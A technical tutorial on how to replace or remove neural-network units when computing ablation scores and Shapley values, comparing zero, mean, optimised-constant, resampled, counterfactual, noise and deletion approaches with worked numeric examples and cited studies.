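Setting the empty coalition's value to 0 is most misleading when v is a loss, because it implies that a network with no units makes no errors. Ancona and colleagues avoid this by defining the total as the loss with all units removed minus the loss with none removed. Their four-unit network outputs the larger of two numbers. Units A and B each supply half the difference between the numbers, one when the first number is larger and the other when the second is. Unit C supplies half the sum of the numbers, and unit D does nothing. The loss is 50 with all four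 units removed and 0 with none removed. If a unit's score is the average rise in loss when it is removed, A and B get 6.25 each, C gets 37.5 and D gets 0, which add up to 50. Setting the empty loss to 0 lowers each score by 50/4 = 12.5. A and B then look harmful at −6.25, and D has the lowest score, −12.5, even though it does nothing.

### When the simplification is harmless

Sometimes v(∅) really is zero. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed data from earlier experiments by Bargmann and Horvitz, which scored each worm by its number of arrivals at the attractant minus its arrivals at a control spot on the opposite side of the plate. A worm with no sense of direction would reach both equally often and score zero on average. Setting v(∅) to zero is therefore reasonable there, although eight other pairs of chemosensory neurons, which the analysis did not include, might still have guided the worms.

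*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) defines v, the value of a set of attention heads, as the joint entropy of their attention patterns, which measures how much the patterns, taken together, vary over 500 reasoning problems. An empty set has no patterns to vary, so its value is zero. The calculation doesn't run an ablated model, so the scores describe variety in the heads' behaviour, not their effect on the answers.

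*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) avoids the empty coalition. It treats the sets of experts that a language model's router picks for individual tokens as coalitions, and counts how often the router picks each set. It then compares each count with an estimate for the same set minus one expert. The estimate is scaled down so that the difference is never negative. When the router picks two or more experts per token, removing one never leaves an empty set.

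In ordinary Shapley pruning, where v(∅) is not zero, the shortcut of setting it to 0 is safe for ranking units within a single set, but not for rules that use the size of the scores. Zhang keeps the smallest group of experts in a layer that covers a given fraction of the total positive score. For example, suppose a layer has ten units, with v(N) = 0.95 and v(∅) = 0.10, and three units score 0.28 each while the other seven share the remaining 0.01 equally. The three strong units cover 99% of the total, so the rule with 95% coverage keeps only them. With v(∅) set to 0, they score 0.29 each and cover only 92%, so the rule also keeps three weak units, which doubles the size of the pruned layer even though the ranking is the same.

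Comparisons between layers are also unreliable if each layer has its own set of Shapley values. Adamczewski and colleagues test their approximations on layers of 10 and 20 units. If removing every unit from either layer left 10% accuracy, recording that accuracy as 0 would add 0.010 to every score in the smaller layer and 0.005 to every score in the larger. A unit in the smaller layer with a correct score of 0.003 would then get 0.013 and rank above a unit in the larger layer with a correct score of 0.006, which would get 0.011.

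## Replacing removed units by a constant: zero, the mean or an optimised value

Any constant stops a unit from responding to the current input, but constants differ in what they leave behind. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, show the difference for attention heads by splitting a head's output on input x into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average output over a reference set of inputs, and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on x. Mean ablation removes δ(x) and keeps μ, while zero ablation removes both.

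In the digit classifier, zeroing every hidden neuron leaves only the output bias b(c). Setting every neuron to its mean leaves

logit(c) = b(c) + w(c,1)·μ(1) + … + w(c,n)·μ(n)

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so this sum equals the intact network's average logit for class c over the reference set. The default class is therefore the one with the largest average logit, which may not be the one with the largest bias.

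The same difference appears when a single unit is removed. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, averages 10, and is added to one class's logit with a weight of 0.5. Setting the activation to zero lowers that logit by about 5 on every image, whereas setting it to its mean changes the logit by at most 0.5. Most of the neuron's score under zero ablation comes from a constant that could have been part of the output bias instead.

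### When zero is a natural choice

Zero suits units that are often inactive. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it may output exactly zero on most inputs, and later layers have received that value throughout training. An attention head has no comparable inactive state, because its output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments on language models but calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model" and repeats the experiments with the mean. Zero can be just as arbitrary for a ReLU neuron whose activation always stays between 9 and 11. One can easily check how often a unit outputs zero before choosing the constant.

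Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also point out that when a network is trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero, later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. They see less value in retraining a network with dropout to make zero ablation accurate, since retraining changes the network under study and encourages redundancy among units. Dropout also doesn't prepare a network for full ablation, because it rarely removes every unit at once. If it removes each of 32 neurons with probability one half, all 32 are missing together about once in four billion draws.

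For pruning, zero ablation predicts the effect of deleting a neuron and changing nothing else. But an engineer can also preserve the neuron's average contribution by adding w(c,i)·μ(i) to each bias b(c), which makes the network no larger or slower. Mean ablation predicts the effect of deleting the neuron with this correction, so the choice of constant should depend on which edit is planned.

### Massive activations

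In LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, a few internal values are thousands of times larger than the typical one. For a short sentence, the hidden state passed between layers contains about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are this large. The 13-billion-parameter version has only two. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested what these values do by overwriting them in the layer where they first appear.

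The table gives the results for both models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
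| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no damage. The largest massive activation in the 7B model averages about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so its mean μ is large and its deviation from the mean δ(x) is comparatively small. Sun and colleagues conclude that these values act as biases. In later layers, attention concentrates on the tokens where they occur, regardless of the rest of the text. The means were computed on a different collection of text from the one used in the perplexity tests, further evidence that the values hardly depend on the input.

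A researcher who ran only the zero ablation could conclude that these four numbers hold vital information about the text, and one who ran only the mean ablation could conclude that they do nothing. Running both is worthwhile because a large drop with zero and none with the mean identifies a unit that supplies a constant.

Both zeroed models also score below chance. Three of the five tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would average about 40%. A consistent preference for the rarer answer on an unbalanced test could explain the low scores, but Sun and colleagues report only the averages.

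### Where zero and the mean agree

Several recent comparisons found much smaller differences. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 40.6 points when the heads' outputs were replaced by zero and by 36.3 when they were replaced by the mean. Accuracy on an arithmetic task fell by 60.2 and 55.4 points respectively. These gaps of four to five points are smaller than the variation between random subsamples of the test data. Accuracy on general tasks fell by one point with either replacement.

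*Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, into 24 groups of components and measured each group's role in recalling facts. The first layer's feed-forward block ranked highest with either constant. The two groups that the analysis focused on were classified as carriers of content with both, although the size of the effect depended on the constant.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared removing a small set of important components with keeping only that set. Removing the set gave results within seven points of each other whether the replacement was zero, the mean or values from other inputs. Keeping only the set preserved the original prediction in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with values from other inputs, partly because zeroing also deleted components that opposed the prediction.

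The choice of constant therefore tends to matter more as more units are missing. This makes it especially important for v(∅), and for the Shapley value, which gives coalitions of every size the same total weight. But the number of missing units is not a reliable guide on its own, since Sun and colleagues found that replacing four values out of 40,000 was enough to break a model.

### What the mean is an average of

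The mean depends on which inputs are averaged. For example, a classifier might have a single hidden unit whose output a is 1 for images of class A and 0 for images of class B. If A's logit minus B's is 4a − 2.4, the intact network classifies every image correctly, because the difference is 1.6 on A and −2.4 on B.

| Replacement value | A's lead over B | Default class | v(∅) if 90% of test images are A |
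|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.4 | B | 10% |
| Mean over balanced data (0.5) | −0.4 | B | 10% |
| Mean over data with 90% in A (0.9) | 1.2 | A | 90% |

Changing the class balance of the reference data raises v(∅) from 10% to 90%, even though the network and the test set stay the same.

For language models, the mean is usually taken over either general text or prompts from the task under study. A standard task for GPT-2 small, indirect object identification, uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". Suppose one attention head raises the logits of all names equally whenever the next word should be a name. Its output is nearly the same on every prompt in this task, so replacing it with the task mean preserves the head's effect and gives the head a score close to zero. A mean over general text would erase most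 of that effect and give the head a high score. The task mean is therefore better for studying how the model picks the right name, and the general mean is better for studying why it produces a name at all.

A token's position also matters. LLaMA2-7B's largest massive activation is on the first token, and it adds only about 0.6 to the mean over a text of 4,096 tokens. Replacing the activation with that mean would remove it almost as completely as replacing it with zero. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) avoids part of this problem by computing separate means for massive activations on first tokens and on later ones.

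Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position, using 20,000 prompts from the indirect-object task. Because the prompts differ in length, the last position of the longest prompt has no other activations to average with. Its mean would be that prompt's own activation, which contains the information the ablation should hide. Li and Janson therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

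Matching of this kind is much harder for free-form reasoning. Park and colleagues asked whether attention heads that appear during reasoning training matter more than heads from the original model. In a pilot on competition mathematics problems, setting five heads of either kind to position-specific means lowered accuracy from about 60% to about 50%. They judged that the mean didn't distinguish the two groups well enough and used zero in their main experiments, partly because their prompts vary widely in length, content and stage of reasoning.

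That pilot is a poor argument for zero, since the two groups may be about equally important. In the main experiments on the same model and the same kind of problem, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score by 7.2 points and zeroing the original heads lowered it by 13.2. Zero did separate the groups, but in the opposite order to what the paper's account of reasoning heads would suggest. Park and colleagues claim only that a large drop after complete removal is evidence that the model needs the heads, not that it precisely measures what the heads contribute.

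### Many means at once

Setting several units to their means can create a combination of values that no input produces, even if each mean is reasonable for its own unit. Suppose two units always output the same number, +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, and a later step multiplies their outputs, as the gated layers of many language models do. The product is 1 on every input. Both means are 0, so setting both units to their means changes the product to 0.

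Means preserve linear relations between units. In this example the two outputs are always equal, and so are their means. Means don't generally preserve nonlinear relations, such as the product of the two outputs being 1. If the next layer is nonlinear, its average output can therefore change even though every ablated unit keeps its average.

Li and Janson explain why the simplest rule, forbidding any combination of values that the intact network never produces, doesn't work for internal units. The value of one neuron can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so overwriting even one of them nearly always creates a new combination. Many such combinations are harmless because later layers respond to them in the same way. A replacement value should therefore be judged by whether it gives later layers false information.

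### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a unit's output can harm a prediction. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in the replacement value. This value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the outputs of the intact units and put later layers in states that training did not prepare them for.

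Their example is a network with two equally likely inputs, x and x′, whose correct labels differ. Only one component carries information about which input the network has received. If that component is removed and the network makes the best prediction it can without it, it gives each label a probability of 50%, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value for x′ while the network processes x, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite. The network has lost no more information about its input in the second case than in the first, so the extra loss comes from spoofing.

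Optimal ablation aims to keep spoofing as small as possible. Let M(x) be the intact network's output on x, and M(x, a) its output when the unit is set to the constant a. The loss gap of that constant is

g(a) = average over x of loss( M(x, a), M(x) )

and the optimal constant a\* is the value that minimises g. For language models, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

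No other replacement that ignores the input can have a smaller gap. Any such method draws its replacement value from a probability distribution, independently of x. Zero and mean ablation always draw the same value, while resampling draws from the unit's values on other inputs. Because the draw is independent of x, the method's gap is the average of g(a) over the values it might draw. This average can't be lower than the smallest value of g, which is g(a\*). For example, if a method draws equally often from three values with gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its gap is 0.5, while always using the best of the three gives 0.2.

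The replacement value must not depend on the input. A value chosen using the input could do better, but only by passing on information that the ablation is supposed to remove.

The best constant, a\*, equals the mean if the output depends linearly on the unit and the loss is squared error. This holds for the logits in the last layer of the digit classifier. If the computation after the unit is nonlinear, the mean can be arbitrarily far from a\*. Li and Janson have no formula for a\* in this case, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

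Their loss compares the ablated network's predictions with the intact network's, not with the correct answers. The intact network matches itself perfectly, so removing a single unit can't give a negative leave-one-out score, whichever constant replaces it. Marginal contributions between two partly ablated networks can still have either sign. If v were accuracy, removing a single unit could improve the result, and its leave-one-out score would then be negative.

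### Results on the indirect-object task

Li and Janson measured the gap for each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, one component at a time. Besides the constants, they tried values from a randomly chosen prompt and counterfactual values, taken from the same prompt with different names.

| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
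|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing zero with a better constant removes nearly nine tenths of the median component's gap under zero ablation. Neither constant contains information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing. By the same reasoning, spoofing causes about two thirds of the median component's gap under mean ablation.

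Massive activations are unlikely to explain why zero ablation does so badly here. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-2's massive activations occur only on the first token, and Li and Janson do not zero that position because it holds the same padding token in every prompt. Researchers who zero every position could see even larger gaps.

The counterfactual row shows why it helps to report both medians and averages. For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, so the two methods nearly agree. But the average optimal gap is 12% of the average counterfactual gap. A few components with very large counterfactual gaps must account for most of the counterfactual average.

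Li and Janson treat the high rank correlation with counterfactual gaps as support for their method, optimal ablation. Counterfactual prompts change only the names, so the replacement values rarely conflict with the rest of the sentence. But those values still depend on the prompt and can carry information about it, and Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation may be the more accurate measure. Two reasonable methods therefore rank components similarly, but the correlation can't establish that either ranking is correct, since nobody knows the true deletion effects.

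### Does an optimised constant answer the same question?

Li and Janson explicitly ask how well the model could have performed without the component. A researcher may instead want to know how much the model relies on the component in normal operation, and the two can differ. An optimised constant may activate another route to the answer that the intact model never uses. The component would then get a low score even though the model relies on it.

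Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely on complex tasks, because a model that kept many unused routes would waste capacity. Their argument is weaker for networks trained with dropout, which they say encourages duplicate computation. The number of optimised constants also matters. A head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers at each position and a feed-forward block outputs 768, so ablating all 156 components means optimising 18,432 numbers, even if the same constants are used at every position. At that scale, optimising the constants resembles training a small part of the model, so the researcher should measure the gap on prompts not used in the optimisation.

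Optimised constants are also awkward for Shapley values because the best constant for one unit depends on which others are missing. For example, the two units that always output the same number, +1 or −1, have a correct product of 1. If only unit 1 is missing and is replaced by a constant a, the product is a on half the inputs and −a on the rest. The mean squared error is then a² + 1, which is smallest when a = 0.

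| Units ablated | Constants | Product | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, constants optimised separately | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, constants optimised together | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

Finding the true optimum for every coalition requires a separate optimisation for each one except the full coalition, or 1,023 optimisations for ten units. Li and Janson are right that the Shapley formula is as compatible with optimal ablation as with any other replacement, but in their own search for important connections they call it intractable to re-optimise the constants for every candidate. Using one fixed set of constants takes less computation, but the proof no longer guarantees the smallest gap for each coalition.

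When every unit is ablated and the input can't reach the output by another route, the best prediction that constants can produce is the average of the intact network's probabilities. If the intact network is always right and nearly certain on a test set with 90% of inputs in class A, that average is about 90% for A. Optimal ablation therefore removes unjustified confidence in the default class, but the fully ablated network still predicts A for every input.

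### A reference that favours neither class

A researcher can avoid a default class by choosing constants for which the network favours no class. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) did this for the input features of two-class networks in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*. They look for replacement values that make the network output exactly the threshold at which a user's decision changes, such as a predicted probability of 50%. The Shapley values then add up to the prediction minus the threshold, so a positive total means that the features together raised the prediction above the threshold.

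Usually infinitely many inputs lie on the threshold. For a network without hidden layers, Izzo and colleagues narrow them down by giving every feature an equally extreme value. They set each positively weighted feature to the same percentile p of its own distribution, and each negatively weighted feature to percentile 100 − p. Suppose a model predicts loan repayment from income (positive weight) and debt (negative weight). At p = 40, the reference applicant has an income at the 40th percentile and a debt at the 60th. As p rises from 0 to 100, the output rises continuously from its minimum to its maximum, so it crosses 50% at some p.

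In a network with hidden layers, this search runs backwards through the layers and treats each neuron as a small network. It produces many reference inputs instead of one, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

Izzo and colleagues compared their neutral reference with zero, the average and two others on synthetic data and on 300 records of credit card customers. Only the neutral reference moved the network's output steadily towards undecided as they removed features. This is partly by design, because they chose the reference to give an undecided output once every feature is removed. In a more independent test of the feature rankings, they retrained the network after replacing the features that each method ranked highest. The neutral reference did best on the credit card data, but values sampled from the dataset did best on the synthetic data, where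 zero also beat some alternatives.

The same idea works for hidden units. In the two-unit classifier from the start, the biases put A ahead by 1, and each intact unit adds 2 to B's logit. If each replacement value adds 0.5 to B's logit instead of 0, A and B tie when both units are replaced. Restoring either unit raises B's lead by 1.5, so each unit's Shapley value is 1.5, compared with 2 under zero ablation. The two values add up to 3, B's lead in the intact network, because v(∅) is zero.

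That works only if v measures the lead or the probability. If v is accuracy, the software's tie-breaking rule still produces a default class.

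## Borrowing values from other inputs, or deleting the unit

Resample ablation replaces a unit's output on input x with its output on a randomly chosen input, the donor. The borrowed value carries no information about x, but unlike a constant it varies from run to run as the unit's own output does. In *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of how a network works, Redwood Research prefers this kind of ablation because "this unit doesn't matter" usually means that later layers don't use the information the unit's output carries about the current input, though they may still need the output to look normal. The claim rarely means that later layers ignore the output altogether. If they did, a researcher could replace it with enormous numbers and see no change.

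The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an example where the two methods give different results. A model trained with dropout normally uses modules M1 and M2, but falls back on M3 when M2 is missing. Zeroing M2 triggers the fallback and hardly changes performance, so M2 looks irrelevant. Borrowing M2's value from another input doesn't trigger the fallback, and performance drops. Both results are correct, because the model normally uses M2 but could do almost as well without it.

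However, a borrowed value is often false for x, so the score includes spoofing. In the last layer of the digit classifier, the average squared change in a logit is exactly twice as large with a random donor as with the mean. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) also found a larger effect from borrowed values in GPT-2 small. When they ablated every component outside a proposed mechanism for the indirect-object task, the remaining components preserved less of the model's behaviour with borrowed values than with means.

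### One donor or many

When a researcher ablates several units, they can all copy from one donor, or each can copy from its own. If all hidden neurons in the digit classifier copy from the same donor, the logits are exactly those of the intact network on the donor. An image of a 3 with a 7 as its donor is classified as a 7. The fully ablated network has no default class, because its output depends on the donor. On a test set with 90% of inputs in class A and 10% in class B, a network that is perfect when intact scores 82% on average if donors are drawn at random from the test set, the same as guessing each class as often as it occurs.

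These unrelated answers are as confident as the intact network's. At 99% confidence on a balanced ten-class task, the fully ablated network therefore has a cross-entropy of about 6.1 nats, the same as if it always gave one fixed answer with that confidence. *Causal scrubbing* uses the loss with shuffled labels as its reference, and notes that this loss is higher than that of a calibrated guess.

Taking each unit's value from a separate donor input can make the network predict the default class again. Suppose 100 hidden units each add 0.1 to B's lead over A on images of B and subtract 0.1 on images of A, and the output biases put A ahead by 3. The intact network classifies every image correctly, because B leads by 7 on images of B and trails by 13 on images of A. The table shows the results of ablating all 100 units, with equal numbers of images from each class.

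| Replacement | B's lead over A | Share of images assigned to B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean | −3 | 0% |
| All units copy from one donor | 7 or −13 | 50% |
| Each unit copies from its own donor | −3 on average, standard deviation 1 | about 0.1% |

When each unit copies its value from a separate donor, about half the units push towards each class and their effects nearly cancel, so the biases determine the output. Using a single donor prevents this only when every unit is ablated. If 50 units stay intact and the other 50 copy from an image of the other class, the two groups cancel and the network outputs A whichever class the input image shows.

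When later layers are nonlinear, contradictory signals can also produce results that never occur normally. In the earlier example, two units both output +1 or both output −1, so their product is always 1. Replacing both outputs with values from one donor keeps the product at 1, but using separate donors makes it −1 half the time. If a unit's Shapley value measures how much restoring the unit reduces squared error on average, each unit's value is 0 with one donor and 1 with separate donors.

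The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* treats both designs as reasonable tests of different hypotheses. Separate donors test the stronger claim that even the correlations between ablated units don't matter. The method's default is a compromise in which unimportant units that feed the same later unit share a donor. It doesn't give every unit its own donor, partly because the same computation can be divided into units in many ways, and each division would give a different experiment. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) takes all replacement values from a single input.

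### Matched inputs

In counterfactual ablation, the donor matches x in everything except the property under study. For example, in the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues pair the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Replacing a unit's value on the first prompt with its value on the second changes the information about names but preserves what the prompts share, including the sentence structure and the need for a name at the end.

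Whether a component counts as important can depend on what the inputs have in common. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that they compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one of its connections only to get each character's position. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, but borrowing its value from another input does not, because positions are the same in every input. The connection is therefore necessary under zero ablation and irrelevant under resample ablation. Three automatic methods for finding important connections, all based on resampling, were perfect when judged against the connections needed under resampling, but seemed to make mistakes when judged against those needed under zero ablation.

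The choice of donor also sets v(∅). Suppose v is the correct name's logit minus the other name's, and averages 3 in the intact model. If the donor prompt swaps the two names' roles, the fully ablated model gives the wrong name a logit that is higher by 3 on average, so v(∅) = −3 and the Shapley values sum to 6. If the donor contains three unrelated names, v(∅) should be near 0 and the sum near 3. In a two-way choice between the names, accuracy is 0% with the swapped donor and about 50% with the unrelated one. These figures hold even in a transformer whose embeddings bypass the ablated units, because matched prompts end in the same word.

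Li and Janson object that someone has to design the pairs. The prompts usually need to line up word for word, and the designer must decide which differences to remove. This is fairly easy when a template generates the prompts, but it may be impossible for more general behaviour. They call the method a partial ablation because the donor depends on x, whereas in a total ablation the replacement is independent of x.

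### Random noise

Adding random noise is also a partial ablation, because the original value is still part of the sum. Suppose an activation is always +1 or −1 and the noise follows a normal distribution. The noisy value has the correct sign 98% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 84% if it is 1, and 63% if it is 3. As Redwood Research points out, noise may have no effect on an activation that is much larger than the noise.

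More noise hides more of the signal, but it also gives later layers values unlike any they received in training. No noise level obviously counts as removing a unit, so v(∅) depends on the level the researcher chooses.

### The same choices for input features

Chen and colleagues distinguish several ways to remove input features when calculating Shapley values, and most of them correspond to ways of replacing hidden units.

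| Removal of input features | Source of the missing values | Closest method for hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A fixed reference input | A constant |
| Marginal | One random example for all missing features | Resampling with one donor |
| Product of marginals | A separate random example for each feature | Resampling with separate donors |
| Conditional | Examples consistent with the features still present | Matched inputs, only loosely |

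Feature methods usually average the model's prediction over many draws and use that average as v, while ablation studies often calculate the score for each draw and then average the scores. The order of averaging and scoring matters if v is a loss, but not if v is a logit. In the balanced ten-class task, averaging the probabilities over all donors gives each class 10%, so the loss of the fully ablated network is 2.3 nats instead of 6.1.

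Marginal and conditional removal can give different scores for the same prediction. Suppose a model outputs 2·x₁, x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and both features average 0. On an input where both are 1, marginal removal gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 0. Conditional removal gives each a score of 1, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The model never uses x₂, so that feature's score comes only from its relationship to x₁ in the data.

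Conditional removal replaces a hidden unit's value with one consistent with the other units in its layer. Because those units nearly determine the value, the replacement would often be nearly the same as the original. Marginal removal avoids this problem, but it can combine borrowed and intact values that never occur together.

### Combinations that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such combinations are almost unavoidable. In their simplest case, two units' outputs on one class fill a disc of radius r. Relative to the disc's centre, one input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first unit's value from the first input with the second unit's value from the second input gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. The same problem arises with every shape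 except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, where any value of one unit can occur with any value of the other.

Such a combination is misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that recognises class A by a positive score. They add the average difference between the classes to an activation from class B, and the score rises from 0 to 0.5. The whole increase comes from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class, so the edit produces the expected answer without showing anything about how the network normally recognises A.

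In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. Liu and Chen then edited activations to change an answer, for example from "he" to "she", and checked whether the change disappeared when they switched off the planted pathways.

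Two standard measures of distance from natural activations failed to identify the misleading edits, which worked through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, their AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random misleading edit above a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. The misleading edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the sound ones. A better test forced later neurons back into the ranges seen on natural inputs and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

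In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. The rate was about 30% for one kind of optimised edit to Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, but Liu and Chen had barred that edit from using the directions that normally carry the answer, so it had to use others. The low rates are reassuring for ordinary edits, although this check misses unusual combinations of individually normal values. The edits also changed only one position in one layer, which disturbs a model much less than ablating most of its units.

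### Deleting a unit

Structural deletion removes the unit and its connections, so it needs no replacement value. Deletion is equivalent to zeroing when later layers only add up weighted outputs, as with the digit classifier's hidden neurons and with attention heads.

The equivalence can fail if the next step normalises the units' outputs. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the layer's average from each value and divides the result by the layer's standard deviation.

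| Treatment of the first unit | Normalised outputs |
|---|---|
| Intact | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Set to zero | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Deleted | 0, 0, 0 |

Zeroing the first unit reverses the sign of all four normalised outputs, including its own. Deleting it leaves three equal values, with no differences to normalise. Transformers usually normalise the running sum of the layers' outputs instead of each head's output separately, so deleting a head is still equivalent to zeroing it.

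Routers cause a similar problem. Suppose a router gives three experts scores of 70, 30 and 20, selects the top two, and rescales those two scores into weights that sum to 1. If the experts' outputs are 10, 4 and 9, the layer outputs 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. A researcher can remove the first expert in three ways.

| Removal of the first expert | Layer output |
|---|---|
| Set its output to zero and keep the weights | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
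| Remove it after selection and rescale the remaining weight | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Remove it before selection, so that the third expert replaces it | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6 |

If the plan is to prune the expert and let the router select another, zero ablation overstates the damage in this example. With every expert removed, the network's output is the same under all of these methods, because the experts contribute nothing. The scores still differ because they also depend on networks with some experts intact.

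### Removing information and retraining

All the methods so far leave the network's remaining weights unchanged. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, instead trained a new network after each removal, a procedure they called remove and retrain (ROAR). They used it to compare methods that rank pixels by importance. In every training and test image, they replaced the pixels each method ranked highest, from 10% to 90% of the total, with the average colour. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images, and repeated the training five times. A ranking is good if accuracy falls quickly as more pixels are replaced.

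When 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images were replaced at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, not far above the 0.1% that a constant answer would get. Networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it. With retraining, several popular methods for ranking pixels were no better than random rankings.

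But a retrained network may solve the task in a different way. In a smaller test, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the label, and removed the other 12 first. A retrained linear model lost no accuracy until the removals reached the four informative features. The original model lost accuracy quickly, because all 16 features contain the same source of noise and it used the 12 uninformative ones to cancel that noise in the other four. Hooker and colleagues treat the early drop as an error of the method without retraining, but the original model did depend on the features that were removed.

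*GANMEX* (2020) makes the related point that ROAR measures which features matter in a dataset more than which features matter to a particular trained model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry importance maps, so even its comparisons between ranking methods need care.

Retraining changes the reference for hidden units too. If a researcher removes every hidden neuron from a classifier and retrains only the output biases, the classifier can at best predict the class frequencies. The default class then becomes the most common class in the training data, even if the original network defaulted to a rare one.

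### Matching the replacement to the question

The table pairs common questions with suitable replacements. The last column describes the fully ablated network when no input information bypasses the scored units.

| Question | Replacement | Fully ablated network |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if an engineer deletes the unit and changes nothing else? | Deletion, or zero where it is equivalent | Gives the default answer set by the remaining biases |
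| What happens if the engineer also adds its average contribution to later biases? | Mean | Gives a default answer that depends on the reference data |
| How well could the network do without the unit's information? | Optimised constant | Gives the best constant prediction it can produce |
| Does the network use the unit's information about the current input? | Value from a random input, with one donor for all units | Answers a different input |
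| Do correlations between the ablated units matter too? | Values from separate random inputs | Receives contradictory signals |
| Does the unit carry one particular property, such as a name? | Value from a matched input | Answers the matched input |
| How well does the network tolerate a disturbance to the unit? | Added noise | Depends on the noise level |
| Could a network learn the task without the unit? | Deletion followed by retraining | Learns the class frequencies |

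## How a systematic wrong answer produces negative contributions

A fully ablated classifier that predicts the same class for every input is wrong on all inputs from other classes. Its recall on the predicted class is already perfect, so restoring a unit can only leave that recall unchanged or lower it. A network small enough to check by hand shows how this produces negative contributions.

### A three-unit network

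The network sorts inputs into three equally common classes, A, B and C. Its output biases are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. It has three units, a, b and c, and each adds 2 to the logit of its own class when it fires and nothing otherwise. Unit a fires on every A input and on no others. Unit b fires on every B input but also misfires on 10% of A inputs, and unit c fires on every C input but also misfires on a different 10% of A inputs.

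The intact network classifies every input correctly. On a B input, B's logit is 2 and A's is 1. On an A input where b misfires, B's logit is again 2, but A's is 1 + 2 = 3. The bias towards A breaks what would otherwise be a tie at 2. It also makes A the default class, because with all units zeroed, the logits are 1, 0 and 0 on every input.

| Units intact | Recall of A | Recall of B | Recall of C | Accuracy |
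|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| a | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| b | 90% | 100% | 0% | 63.3% |
| c | 90% | 0% | 100% | 63.3% |
| a and b | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
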